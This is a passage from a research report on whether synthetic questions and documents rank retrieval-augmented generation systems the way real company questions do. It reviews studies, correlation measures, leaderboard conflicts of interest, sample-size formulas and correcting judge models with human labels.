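*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg and colleagues) comes closest to Harrow's situation. Two of its four datasets come from the software company Pega, one covering the documentation of a product called Launchpad (378 documents) and the other covering sales material (29,987 documents). The human questions in these two are real ones that users asked Pega's own assistants, and the gold answers are corrected versions of the assistants' replies. The other two datasets, SQuAD and ASQA, use Wikipedia. Each dataset has 94 to 100 human questions and 100 written by GPT-4o.

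The team first varied the retrieval settings and kept the answering model the same. The baseline retrieved up to five passages of 1,000 words each, provided they were similar enough to the question. The alternatives retrieved one passage, ten passages, or ten passages with no minimum similarity. Agreement between the human and generated questions depended on the measure:

- BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the gold answer, gave an average tau of 0.84 over the four datasets.
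- Similarity in meaning to the gold answer gave 0.67.
- Context precision, a judge model's rating of whether the relevant passages come first, gave 0.08.

Context precision failed because the generated questions were too easy for this metric. The top passage was usually enough to answer them, so all four settings scored high. On most of the human question sets, retrieving only one passage gave clearly lower scores.

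The good agreement on the other measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the settings differ mainly in how much text they retrieve, and more text usually gave better answers. Any set of questions that benefits from more text will produce nearly the same order. All four settings also used the same embedding model, so the experiment is evidence about tuning one vector search, not about choosing between vector search, keyword search and an agent.

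The team then kept the baseline retrieval settings and compared five answering models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. The human and generated questions often produced different rankings. On some combinations of dataset and measure, tau was negative, meaning that the two sets of questions ranked most pairs of models in the opposite order.

Van Elburg and colleagues suggest two reasons why the rankings of answering models differed between generated and real questions. First, the generated questions were simpler and more specific, so they allowed fewer good answers. A real Launchpad user asked "What is a query in data connection?", which one model might answer in a sentence and another in a page. Such differences in style hardly arise when every system uses the same answering model. Second, GPT-4o may have had an advantage on questions it wrote itself,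 a bias discussed in the previous section.

The disagreement also appeared on two measures that don't use the gold answer, so the style of the gold answers can't fully explain it. Refusals may have contributed. The prompt told the models to decline if the passages didn't contain the answer, and a refusal scored zero on the other measures. A cautious model would therefore lose more points on vague human questions than on clear generated ones.

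These results are probably worse than a careful builder would get today. The team deliberately used a simple prompt with no examples and no filtering, and the models are now old. All 100 generated sales questions came from just 20 of the 29,987 documents. The human benchmark is also flawed because Pega's gold answers started as replies from its own assistants, so BLEU may give higher scores to answering models that write like those assistants.

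### Ranking models without retrieval

Majurski and Matuszek (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, but for a different task. They took 100 passages from each of 12 question sets and had language models write new questions about them. Thirteen models then answered the generated and human-written questions without seeing the passages. This tests what a model already knows, whereas Harrow's assistant has to answer from documents that no model has seen.

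They report two correlations between the results on human and generated questions. Pearson's measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how closely the rankings agree. Both are 1 for perfect agreement. The table shows some of the models they used to write questions.

| Authoring model | Scores (Pearson), multiple choice | Scores (Pearson), open-ended | Ranks (Spearman), multiple choice | Ranks (Spearman), open-ended |
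|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of five models | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The paper's headline rank correlation, 0.91, comes from multiple-choice questions. The same mix of authoring models reached only 0.61 on open-ended questions, which are closer to what employees ask a search assistant. Majurski and Matuszek write that their findings are the same for both formats, but the rank correlation was lower on open-ended questions for 10 of the 13 authoring models.

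A more capable authoring model doesn't always produce a better test. GPT-4.1 produced a worse one than the much smaller Gemma 3 27B. GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that every model scored near 100%, leaving only tiny differences to rank them by. Its questions were also very long, and across authoring models, longer questions tended to raise scores, perhaps because the extra detail helps a model recall the answer. A builder can tell that a test is too easy without any real questions, by checking whether nearly all the systems get nearly everything right.

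Llama 4 Maverick had reworded most of the human questions in this comparison to make sense without the passage and had written the wrong options. It was also the authoring model with the highest multiple-choice rank correlation. Majurski and Matuszek report that rewording with other models made little difference, so this probably isn't the main reason for its high correlation.

A further test avoided the problem by generating questions from six textbooks and comparing the results with those on matching subjects in MMLU-Pro, an existing benchmark of academic knowledge. The rank correlation was 0.83, even though the generated questions didn't cover the same topics as the MMLU-Pro questions. The researchers checked 120 of the generated questions by hand and found that 111 were well formed and had a correct answer.

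### What tau can hide

With few systems, two rankings can easily agree by chance. Four systems have 24 possible orders, so a random ranking has a 1 in 24 (4%) chance of matching the real one exactly and a 4 in 24 (17%) chance of reaching a tau of at least 0.67. Five systems have 120 possible orders, so an exact match is less likely to happen by chance. Van Elburg and colleagues didn't calculate statistical significance because they had so few systems.

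Repeating the comparison on several datasets makes it easier to rule out chance. An average tau of about 0.84 over four datasets corresponds to roughly two reversed pairs out of 24. If the datasets were independent, random rankings would agree this closely only about once in 3,800 tries, so chance is a poor explanation for the BLEU result. The general benefit of retrieving more text explains it better.

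With many systems, chance matters less, but tau can hide disagreement about the best ones. The ten best of 31 systems form 45 pairs. With human labels, Rahmani and colleagues found 43 reversed pairs in total, so tau would be the same if the generated queries had almost completely reversed the top ten and ranked everything else perfectly. This is very unlikely to have happened, but tau alone can't rule it out. Many pairs in such a test contain a strong system and a weak one, and almost any set of questions would rank those correctly. Harrow has probably ruled out the weak systems already and needs to choose between strong ones.

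*Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 search systems in each of three languages, using searches in which people describe something whose name they have forgotten. When GPT-4o wrote Japanese queries from a Japanese prompt, the average Pearson correlation with the scores on real queries was 0.95, but Kendall's tau was only 0.45, which means that about 27% of the pairs of systems were in opposite orders. A few very good or very bad systems can produce a high Pearson correlation even if the order of the rest is badly wrong.

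Their average tau ranged from 0.44 to 0.75 across languages and prompts. *NormasTCU* (2026) follows a convention from the researcher Ellen Voorhees, in which a tau of 0.9 or more means that two rankings are equivalent in practice and one below 0.8 means that they differ noticeably. All of the averages fall in the noticeably different range. The real queries weren't ideal either, because He and colleagues used machine translations of English queries for languages where they couldn't find enough real ones.

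Even two sets of real questions would sometimes rank systems differently. Suppose system A answers 60% of all employee questions correctly and system B answers 55%, and only one of them is right on a quarter of the questions. In a random sample of 100 questions, the measured gap has a standard error of about five points, so B scores higher roughly 16% of the time. Two separate samples of this size would give opposite rankings roughly 27% of the time.

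A tau between the rankings from real and generated questions is hard to judge without knowing how closely rankings from different sets of real questions agree. *BenchBrowser* (2026) estimates this by repeatedly drawing two random subsets of the same size from the real questions, ranking the systems on each, and calculating tau between the two rankings. If the rankings from two sets of 50 real questions had a tau of only 0.7, it would be unreasonable to expect 50 generated questions to reach 0.9.

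### Comparing how much each system gains

Most systems score higher on generated questions than on real ones. The ranking doesn't change if every system gains the same amount. Two systems change places only if the weaker one's gain exceeds the stronger one's by more than the gap between their scores on real questions.

In *Generative Benchmarking*, Hong, Troynikov and colleagues (2025) tested how closely rankings from generated questions match those from real ones. They used the documentation of Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers, and questions that users had asked its support bot. The researchers worked at Weights & Biases and at Chroma, which sells a vector search database. They labelled 693 of the real questions by hand and found a relevant document for 560.

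For the generated set, a language model first removed documents that users would be unlikely to ask about, such as funding announcements, which cut the collection from 13,319 documents to 8,490. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote a question for each remaining document. Its prompt included a description of the users and some real questions as examples. The table shows Recall@10, in percent, for four embedding models.

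| Embedding model | Real questions | Generated questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage 3 Large | 67.0 | 67.9 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI 3 Large | 55.2 | 60.2 | 5.0 |
| Jina v3 | 51.1 | 53.2 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI 3 Small | 43.9 | 53.0 | 9.1 |

The order is the same in both columns, but Jina's lead over OpenAI's small model shrinks from 7.2 points on real questions to 0.2 on generated ones. On NDCG, the order of the two models reverses when generated questions replace real ones.

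The generated questions were still more useful than a public leaderboard. On MTEB, a widely used set of tests for embedding models, Jina consistently beat OpenAI's large model in English, but it scored lower than OpenAI's model on both the real and the generated questions. Hong and colleagues also generated questions without the description or the examples. The models ranked in a similar order on these questions, but their scores were further above their scores on real questions. The examples therefore helped more with estimating performance than with ranking the models, at least on this one dataset.

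The same researchers found a reason to distrust tests on public data. When Claude wrote questions about English Wikipedia passages from an existing benchmark, about 12% were nearly identical to the human question for the same passage, and some matched it word for word. Claude had probably seen the benchmark in training. A model that remembers the human questions will write a set that agrees with them unusually well. Such memory could have raised agreement in the experiments on SQuAD and other public sets, but it wouldn't help at Harrow.

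Kucia and Gawlik found larger gains when they switched from their students' questions to generated ones. The share of questions with the right page in the top five rose by 36.9 points for the combined keyword and vector system, and by 30.4 for vector search alone. As a result, the combined system went from trailing vector search by 1.8 points to leading it by 4.7.

Kucia and Gawlik call this an inversion of the ranking, but the combined system trailed by only three of the students' 165 questions. The students also asked about the same few pages so often that a system could match the best result (54.5%) by always returning the five most popular pages. Adding keyword matching no longer helped on these questions, but the data don't show that it was harmful. The lost advantage may be enough for a company to reject the combined system, which was slower.

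Hussain and Nielbo's study of the Danish encyclopedia has stronger evidence that generated queries can reverse the choice of search method. It used 1,000 real queries and 1,000 in each of three generated styles. They compared using the compute-heavy HyDE method for every search with a cascade that starts with a search needing less compute and calls a language model only if the first search finds nothing. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and a search that found nothing got 1.

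| Queries | Cascade | HyDE every time |
|---|---|---|
| Real | **4.08** | 3.94 |
| Generated, unedited | 4.56 | **4.61** |
| Generated, rewritten as keywords | 4.47 | **4.61** |
| Generated, rewritten as natural questions | **4.62** | 4.61 |

The keyword queries were the most misleading, although they looked the most like real queries, with a median length of 6 words compared with 5.5. The natural questions were more than twice as long but produced the correct ranking, by a margin of only 0.01. Imitating the length and form of real queries is therefore not enough, because the ranking here depends on whether the queries use the same words as the articles.

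### Why retrieval settings transfer better than model choice

The choice of how many passages to retrieve should transfer well from generated questions to real ones. A system that retrieves ten passages uses the same embedding and answering models as one that retrieves five. If generated questions are easier to match to documents or easier to answer, both systems benefit by a similar amount.

Different retriever designs have less in common than different settings of one retriever, so generated questions can favor one design over another. Keyword search gains most when the questions repeat the documents' wording, while vector search may gain more when they paraphrase it. Harrow's choice between keyword search, vector search and an agent is closer to the options that Kucia and Gawlik's generated benchmark ranked incorrectly than to the settings that van Elburg and colleagues ranked successfully.

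Answering models differ in even more ways, including the length and style of their answers, their willingness to refuse and their relation to the authoring model. In Gill and colleagues' reading test on negation, for example, models' scores rose by different amounts, which moved GPT-4o from last place to first.

The type of question also affects which model is best. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) compared eight answering models that all used the same keyword search. Different models led on different measures, and the pattern differed between closed questions, which have a definite answer, and open-ended ones. A generated set with too many closed questions could therefore make the wrong model rank first, even if each question were realistic.

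The same paper also gives a reason not to trust every ranking of retrievers. For 21 retrievers, the rank correlation between closed and open-ended questions was only 0.55 at first, but it rose to 0.89 with measures that account for how much of the needed information a retriever finds. Rankings can therefore be stable across question types, depending on how the builder scores the retrievers.

Harrow can use the differences in gains to estimate roughly how large a lead it needs to trust a ranking. The largest such difference between any two systems was about 8 points in both Hong and colleagues' test and Kucia and Gawlik's. If keyword search led vector search by 20 points on generated questions about Harrow's own files, it would probably still lead on real questions, but a 3-point lead over the agent could easily reverse.

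## Testing whether rankings hold when generated documents replace real ones

If Harrow relies on a published synthetic corpus instead of its own files, both the documents and the questions change. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether the result transfers, which would mean running the same systems on a synthetic company archive and on a real company's internal documents.

Sun and colleagues had the EnterpriseRAG-Bench corpus, part of Onyx's internal data and three working retrievers, which is most of what they needed to test whether rankings hold on real documents. But they compared only how similar the documents in each collection were to one another, and reported no search results on the Onyx data. They may have lacked labelled questions.

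According to *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, agents for company systems can't be evaluated on customers' production data at all. That may be true for a vendor, but several companies have tested on private material of their own:

- Researchers at Databricks, in *KARL* (2026), tested language models on 57 questions about internal product-management notes.
- Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseClawBench*, turned real work sessions into 852 tasks for agents. They published their method and scores but kept the data private.
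- Huang, Schussheim and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Language Models as Efficient Enterprise Search Relevance Labelers*, used 923 pairs of queries and documents from inside Microsoft, graded by trained people, to test models that judge relevance.

None of these is a comparison with a generated company archive, but they show that a company can publish scores without publishing its files.

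### The nearest direct test

The closest existing experiment uses general-interest text. *GenTREC* (Türkmen, Kutlu and colleagues, 2025) used 300 search topics that people had written for TREC and 96,196 documents generated by GPT-3.5. Some documents were meant to be relevant to a topic, some only to look relevant, and the rest covered random subjects. The team then ranked ten search systems on this collection and on the real one, which has about 528,000 documents, mostly news.

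The table shows Kendall's tau for three measures. P@10 and P@100 are the shares of the first 10 and first 100 results that are relevant. The last column gives the average over the six pairings of four separate sets of real topics, all searched in the same real documents.

| Measure | Generated documents against real ones | Small sample of the real documents against all of them | Real topic sets against each other |
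|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| P@100 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| P@10 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.74 |

Measured by MAP and P@100, replacing the real documents with generated ones changed the system ranking no more than cutting the real collection to the same size did. The same two systems also ranked highest on both generated and real documents.

P@10 is the most worrying result, because a RAG system usually passes only the first few results to its answering model. Every system scored above 0.8 on the generated documents, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 on the real ones, so the generated collection hardly distinguished them. The small sample of real documents has the same tau of 0.23, but probably for a different reason. Sampling reduces the relevant documents per topic from 75 to about 14, whereas the generated collection, which is the same size as the sample, has 63. A company benchmark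 is less likely to saturate P@10, since EnterpriseRAG-Bench has only about 1.5 gold documents per question.

When Türkmen and colleagues removed the deliberately misleading documents, the ranking of systems by P@10 moved closer to the ranking on real documents in almost every comparison. They suggest that some of the removed documents may have been relevant after all, in which case systems lost credit for finding them.

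The method also worked badly for topics about particular past events. In a manual check of ten topics, an average of 83% of the documents meant to be relevant were relevant. But none of the 48 for a topic on attacks by Africanized bees described an actual attack. Across seven more topics of this kind, an average of 37% were relevant. Most of Harrow's questions are about particular events, so a topic alone would be a poor prompt for generating Harrow's documents.

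The ten systems were combinations of keyword search, two vector retrievers and a model that reorders results. The experiment makes it more plausible that generated documents can preserve a ranking, but it doesn't test the choice Harrow faces, because none of the systems was an agent.

### Rankings on other real documents

Another approach is to compare the order of keyword search, vector search and agents on the synthetic corpus with their order in separate studies of real documents. Three of these studies haven't come up before:

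- *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) covers the documents of a scientific facility. Keyword search had a Recall@10 of 63.1%, vector search 52.8% and a combination of the two 61.9%.
- *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers four Indian regulatory documents. Keyword search won on two and vector search on the other two. Three of the five embedding models usually beat keyword search, while another usually lost to it.
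- *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) covers patient records. With each of three low-cost answering models, vector search led keyword search by about ten points on the share of facts found. Agents did no better than vector search.

| Documents | Written by | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseRAG-Bench, tested by Sun and colleagues | Model | 511,962 documents | Keyword, then agent, then vector |
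| Same corpus, tested by Wang and colleagues | Model | 1,144 documents | Agent, then keyword, then vector |
| Same corpus, tested by Wang and colleagues | Model | 511,959 documents | Keyword, then agent, with vector close behind |
| TechQA support notes, tested by Sharma and colleagues | People | At most 5,000 passages | Agents ahead of both keyword and vector |
| Scientific facility | People | 10,000-entry index | Keyword ahead of vector |
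| Regulatory documents | People | 4 documents | Depends on the document and embedding model |
| Health records | People | One patient's record at a time | Vector ahead of keyword, agents no better than vector |

The first three rows use the same corpus, so their agreement about vector search doesn't show whether the results transfer to real company documents. *SAG2* (2026) describes a retriever that combines keyword search with model judgements. The retriever's gap to plain keyword search stayed between 13 and 15.5 points as the EnterpriseRAG-Bench corpus grew from 21,614 documents to its full size. This makes the result on that corpus more reliable, but it doesn't test transfer because the corpus is the same.

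The rankings differ between the real collections, which vary in too many ways for anyone to say why. Sharma and colleagues tested on a small corpus, and agents also did well on a small corpus in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so these two results are consistent. But Sharma and colleagues' vector search used a small, old embedding model. The facility's benchmark has only 50 questions. Searching one patient's record is also quite unlike searching a company's whole archive.

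Public company text, such as that in *EKRAG* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), would allow larger tests, but much of it lacks internal jargon. Good labels also take a lot of time to produce. Sharma and colleagues report that people spent 12,000 hours annotating ViDoRe V3, a benchmark for retrieving document pages.

### Rankings of models on private notes

The Databricks scores offer some evidence for choosing a language model but not a retriever, since every model used only vector search. *KARL* reports results for ten existing models on the private notes and on five public collections, which cover web pages, biomedical abstracts, software documentation, financial reports and Wikipedia.

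Tau calculated from these scores ranges from 0.29 to 0.58 between the private ranking and each public one, with an average of 0.39. The public rankings agree with each other only slightly better, with an average of 0.45, so the kind of task seems to matter about as much as whether the documents are private.

Claude 4.6 Opus came first on the private notes and on three public collections, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet came third on two public collections but last on the notes. Because there were only 57 private questions, some of the changes in the middle of the ranking must be noise. Still, a company that relied on a single public collection to compare models could easily have misidentified the second-best one.

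### Why vector search does badly on EnterpriseRAG-Bench

Keyword search beat vector search by 12 points even on the benchmark's Semantic questions, whose roundabout wording should favour vector search. Whether Harrow should expect the same result depends on what caused it.

Sun and colleagues suggest that embedding models train on public text, which contains few project codenames, tickets or internal chats. In the Microsoft paper's example, "iris" on the web probably means part of the eye, but in the query "iris project date" it may mean a colleague or a project. If this explanation is right, vector search should perform poorly at Harrow too, because no embedding model has learned what a P4 is.

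A rival explanation is that the generated text is too uniform. One model wrote documents about one company from the same overview, so their vectors may lie unusually close together, which would make them hard for the retriever to distinguish. The high similarity between unrelated topics in the corpus fits this explanation. If it's right, vector search should do better on Harrow's more varied files.

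A third possibility is that generated documents make keyword search look too good. Huang and colleagues found in their study of retriever bias that machine-written text contains rarer words on average than human text. Machine-written text also tends to name things more explicitly. Both traits help keyword search, and their benefit would shrink on real files.

The existing evidence doesn't settle the matter, but it counts somewhat against crowding as the main cause:

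- In Wang and colleagues' smallest corpus, vector search already trailed keyword search by 16.6 points. Adding over half a million generated documents widened the gap only to 20.6. However, the smallest corpus was already full of near misses, so it was never an uncrowded starting point.
- Machine-written text isn't always crowded. In Türkmen and colleagues' comparison, topics in the real news collection lay closer together than those in the generated one. Their documents had no shared company overview, though, which may be what causes the crowding.
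- Keyword search also won on the scientific facility's real documents, so generated text isn't necessary for such a result.

The health records fit the lack-of-exposure explanation fairly well, since public text contains a lot of medical vocabulary but few codenames. But this is a guess, and the collections differ in many other ways.

Two experiments would separate the explanations better. In one, Harrow would have a model rewrite its whole archive, not just the gold documents, keeping every fact, name and technical term, and then run both retrievers on the old and new versions. If the only problem is that embedding models handle the vocabulary poorly, neither score should change much. If uniform text is the problem, vector search should get worse. If generated text helps keyword search, its score should improve.

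The other experiment would replace codenames and in-house terms with plain descriptions in both the documents and the questions. "P4" might become "the small chemical pump". If vector search improves a lot, unfamiliar vocabulary was hurting its results. The gap between vector and keyword search would be misleading, because keyword search would lose its rare words and probably get worse even if unfamiliar vocabulary wasn't the problem for vector search.

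Training the embedding model on company documents would be a less informative test. It would teach the model the vocabulary, but it could also spread out document embeddings that are crowded together, so either change could explain an improvement.

### Who owns the leaderboard

Onyx, which sells a company search product, built EnterpriseRAG-Bench, supplied the only real company data used to check the benchmark's realism, and runs the leaderboard, where its own product comes first. On the benchmark's website, Sun and colleagues list Onyx with GPT-5.4 at 72.4, followed by OpenClaw at 68.2 and OpenAI File Search at 61.0. They also advertise the test as "built on company-internal data", although they say further down that the company is synthetic.

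The scores may still be right, and Onyx offers more safeguards than many vendors do. The documents, questions, generation code and scoring code are public under a permissive licence. Developers of open-source systems submit code that Onyx reruns, and vendors of closed systems give Onyx access to test their products itself. Outside teams have used the data, and Wang and colleagues confirmed that keyword search beats vector search on it.

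Despite these safeguards, nobody outside Onyx can repeat the comparison with its internal data. Onyx also knew the corpus before its competitors did, and now that all 500 questions are public, any vendor can tune a product to them. Configuration also affects scores, as the wide gap between Wang and colleagues' three agent programs showed, so whoever sets up a competitor's product can unintentionally change its result.

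The 4.2-point lead is also small enough that it could partly be luck, since Wang and colleagues' margins of error for a single system on these 500 questions are a little over three points either way. An independent group could use the public code to generate a different company, keep the questions secret and retest the leading products. This would expose tuning to the published questions, but a product tuned to the general style of generated documents would keep its advantage.

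### The four-cell experiment

A decisive experiment would run the same systems on all four combinations of real or generated documents and real or generated questions. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025) did this on a very small scale in *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*, using human-written and model-edited web documents with human and generated queries. Of the three types of ranker they compared, those based on language models came first when both documents and queries were human-written, and last in the other three combinations. But each search covered only five documents, most of them relevant, and the types' scores never differed by more than 0.6 points. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether rankings transfer from generated documents to real ones.

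In a company, the difficulty is that a real question usually has no answer in an invented archive. Harrow could get around this by making a generated twin of its own archive:

1. People and a language model extract a log of events from the real documents, such as the P4 leaks and the switch to Velda.
2. A model writes a new archive from the log without seeing the original text, matching the number and types of documents.
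3. Harrow collects real questions from employees and keeps those that the log can answer.
4. A model writes a second set of questions, half from real documents and half from generated ones, because each half will share some wording with its source.
5. People check the gold answers and gold documents separately in each archive.
6. The same eight or more systems, with fixed settings, answer both sets of questions in both archives.

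The invented results below show by how many points keyword search leads vector search. A negative number means that vector search is ahead.

| | Real questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Real documents | −3 | +2 |
| Generated documents | +8 | +13 |

Here, generated questions add 5 points to keyword search's lead and generated documents add 11. A company that saw only the fully synthetic result, a 13-point lead for keyword search, would buy the worse system. Experiments that replace only the questions, such as those in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, cover only the top row and would miss the larger effect of generated documents.

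The two effects might also reinforce each other. If the bottom-right figure were +25, generated questions would add 5 points with real documents but 17 with generated ones, perhaps because the same model's habits appear in both the questions and the documents. Adding the two separate effects would then not predict the fully synthetic result.

Harrow would need many questions. If one retriever succeeds and the other fails on a quarter of them, 200 questions give each lead a margin of error of about 7 points. The difference between the leads in two cells has a margin of about 10 points if their errors are independent, and probably less if both cells use the same questions. Halving these margins would take 800 questions.

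The company could run the test internally and publish only the scores for each cell and question type, the prompts, the software versions and the settings. It should settle on the systems and the analysis before seeing any results, and let an outside auditor rerun part of the test on site. Databricks already has labelled questions about its internal notes, so it would mainly need more questions, a keyword retriever and a generated counterpart to the notes. Onyx has the documents and the generation code, but results from a company that doesn't sell a search product would be more convincing.

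A twin based on Harrow's own history would resemble Harrow more closely than any public benchmark could, so good agreement between rankings on the twin and on the real documents would show only the best case. The same systems should therefore also run on EnterpriseRAG-Bench. Comparing their ranking there with their ranking on Harrow's real documents and questions would be the direct test that is still missing.

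## Calibrating against a small sample of real questions and reporting the result

Few companies will build a generated twin of their archive, but many could label 150 real questions. Suppose keyword search and the agent scored close together on a synthetic benchmark, with vector search well behind. Harrow now wants to test the two leaders on its own documents, using real questions from its employees.

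### Sampling and labelling real questions

Harrow has no search assistant yet, so its questions have to come from help-desk messages and intranet searches. It should sort a few months of these by type and draw at random within each type. If 70% of them are lookups, 70% of the sample should be too.

If a company already has a working assistant, drawing the sample at random from all the questions users have asked avoids the bias of using only those whose answers users rated. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated such ratings under various assumptions about who responds. The plain average was 25 to 43 percentage points away from the true quality. Their best correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but it needed a rough idea of how much more often unhappy users respond.

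Filtering the sample can also distort it. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, an expert kept only the relevant and sensible questions from the company's assistants. Harrow should keep vague and unanswerable questions, because employees will continue to ask them.

Someone who knows the subject should write each gold answer from the files before seeing any system's answer. Graders should then see the systems' answers in random order, without product names or giveaways such as the folder paths an agent cites. A second person should check some of the labels, as in an audit of a synthetic benchmark.

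Testing only the two leading systems means grading 300 answers and making one comparison. Adding vector search would raise this to 450 answers and three comparisons, each of which could produce a false positive.

Harrow should also set its decision rule before it sees any results. The agent costs far more to run, so the rule might be to buy keyword search unless the agent leads by at least 5 points and the 95% confidence interval for its lead excludes zero. If the two products cost the same, Harrow could buy the one with the higher score.

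### Comparing two systems question by question

Suppose the agent and keyword search are both right or both wrong on 120 of the 150 questions. Of the other 30, only the agent answers 20 correctly, and only keyword search answers 10 correctly. The agent's accuracy is therefore higher by 10/150, or 6.7 percentage points.

The 120 questions on which the systems agree don't help decide which is better. If the systems were equally good, each of the other 30 would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10, in either direction, would be about 0.10. By this two-sided sign test, the lead is not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% interval for the lead runs from about −0.4 to 13.7 points. Under its rule, Harrow buys keyword search, although the agent may well be better.

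Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of questions such a comparison needs. If the systems differ on a share d of questions and the true lead is L, the number is about

7.85 × (d − L²) / L²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a significance threshold of 0.05 and an 80% chance of detecting the lead. With d = 0.20 and L = 0.067, Harrow needs about 350 questions. With 150, it would detect a true lead of this size less than half the time.

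| True lead, if the systems differ on 20% of questions | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 3 points | about 1,740 |
| 5 points | about 620 |
| 6.7 points | about 350 |
| 10 points | about 150 |

Harrow shouldn't keep adding questions and repeating the test until the result is significant, because each repeat is another chance of a false alarm. Kotawala also calculated a stricter threshold that allows for continuous checking, but it roughly doubled the number of questions needed on a public benchmark of 12,032 questions. A simpler solution is to treat the first 150 questions as a pilot and draw a new sample of 350.

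The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If 40 of them concern the same P4 leak, they carry less information than 40 unrelated ones. For one pair of models on the public benchmark, the number of questions needed rose from 432 to 13,621 when Kotawala accounted for similar results within each subject.

The sign test suits answers graded right or wrong. For partial credit, such as completeness scores, Kotawala recommends a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the questions and recalculates the lead. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 questions, because most kinds were too narrow in simulations.

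### Matching the question types to the query log

A proportional sample of 150 contains only a few questions of each rare type. If Harrow wants to know how the systems handle those, it can sample more of them and then weight each type's score by its share of the log. In this invented example, Harrow samples 50 questions of each type:

| Question type | Share of log | Keyword search | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
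| Lookups | 70% | 80% | 74% |
| Explanations | 20% | 60% | 66% |
| Every relevant document | 10% | 30% | 56% |
| **Unweighted average** | | **56.7%** | **65.3%** |
| **Weighted by the log** | | **71.0%** | **70.6%** |

Weighting removes the agent's lead of almost nine points. The sign test no longer applies directly, because it counts every question equally, so Harrow would need an interval for the weighted lead. Weighting also reduces precision. If scores vary equally within each question type, these 150 questions give an overall score about as precise as 93 questions drawn in proportion to the log.

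Harrow can apply the same weights to a synthetic benchmark. Sharma and colleagues, for example, spread their generated questions almost evenly across personas, so their overall scores don't predict performance for any particular workforce. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends weights estimated from usage logs for this reason. In the simplest version of its theoretical model, a benchmark that counts every area of knowledge equally, regardless of size, is twice as optimistic about reliability as it should be.

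Weights correct the mix of question types but don't change the questions themselves. If generated lookup questions copy the documents' wording, they remain too easy whatever their weight. A benchmark also can't predict performance on a question type it doesn't include.

### Correcting a judge model with human labels

Harrow could have a judge model grade thousands of further answers, but the judge may be too lenient. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that a small human-labelled set gives a noisy estimate, while the judge's grades alone give a biased one. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines the human labels with the judge's grades by taking the judge's average on many unlabelled items and adding the average human-minus-judge difference on the labelled ones.

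Suppose the judge accepts 80% of the agent's answers to 2,000 unlabelled questions. On 150 labelled questions, it accepts 82% and people accept 74%. The corrected estimate is

0.80 + (0.74 − 0.82) = 0.72

This is lower than the human figure of 0.74 because the labelled questions seem to have been slightly easy. The judge gave higher grades on them than on the larger sample.

The margin of error depends on how consistently the judge errs. Suppose it accepts 15 answers that people reject and rejects three that people accept. The 95% margin is then about 5.7 points either way, compared with 7.0 for the human labels alone. Harrow would need about 230 human labels to get the same precision without a judge. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its grades and people's is at least 0.4, and not worth using below about 0.2. The squared correlation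 in this example is 0.45.

Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) introduced the method to RAG evaluation in *ARES*. Unlabelled questions have no gold answers, so their judges assess whether the retrieved passage is relevant and whether the answer is faithful to it and addresses the question. They trained small models as judges on generated questions and answers, including deliberately wrong ones. On existing RAG systems, the corrected scores gave a Kendall's tau of 0.91 with the true ranking for passage relevance and 0.97 for answer relevance, with 95% intervals averaging 7.4 and 6.1 points wide. They varied the number of human labels from 25 to 400 and found that the method needed at least 150.

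The correction improved rankings only slightly. On nine mock systems with success rates spaced 2.5 points apart, average tau rose from 0.88 to 0.92, equivalent to ordering less than one more of the 36 pairs correctly. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the same 300 labels for all nine systems. Sharing a correction across systems saves work, but it does little to reduce favouritism, and the same is true of a correction based on a judge's average error rates.

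Arawjo therefore recommends labelling the same questions for every system, with at least 30 labels per system. A constructed example shows why. A tool for practising job interviews gave written feedback on 60 sessions under two prompts, one of which made the feedback shorter. The judge favoured long answers and scored the two versions almost equally, with the brief one 0.08 points lower out of 25. After a correction from 15 labelled sessions, the brief version led by 1.43 points, close to the true lead of 1.5 built into the data. The correction was needed even though the judge had looked reliable, with an agreement score of 0.83 against the human grades. Arawjo also warns against adjusting the judge's prompt on the labelled questions, because this makes its errors look smaller than they are.

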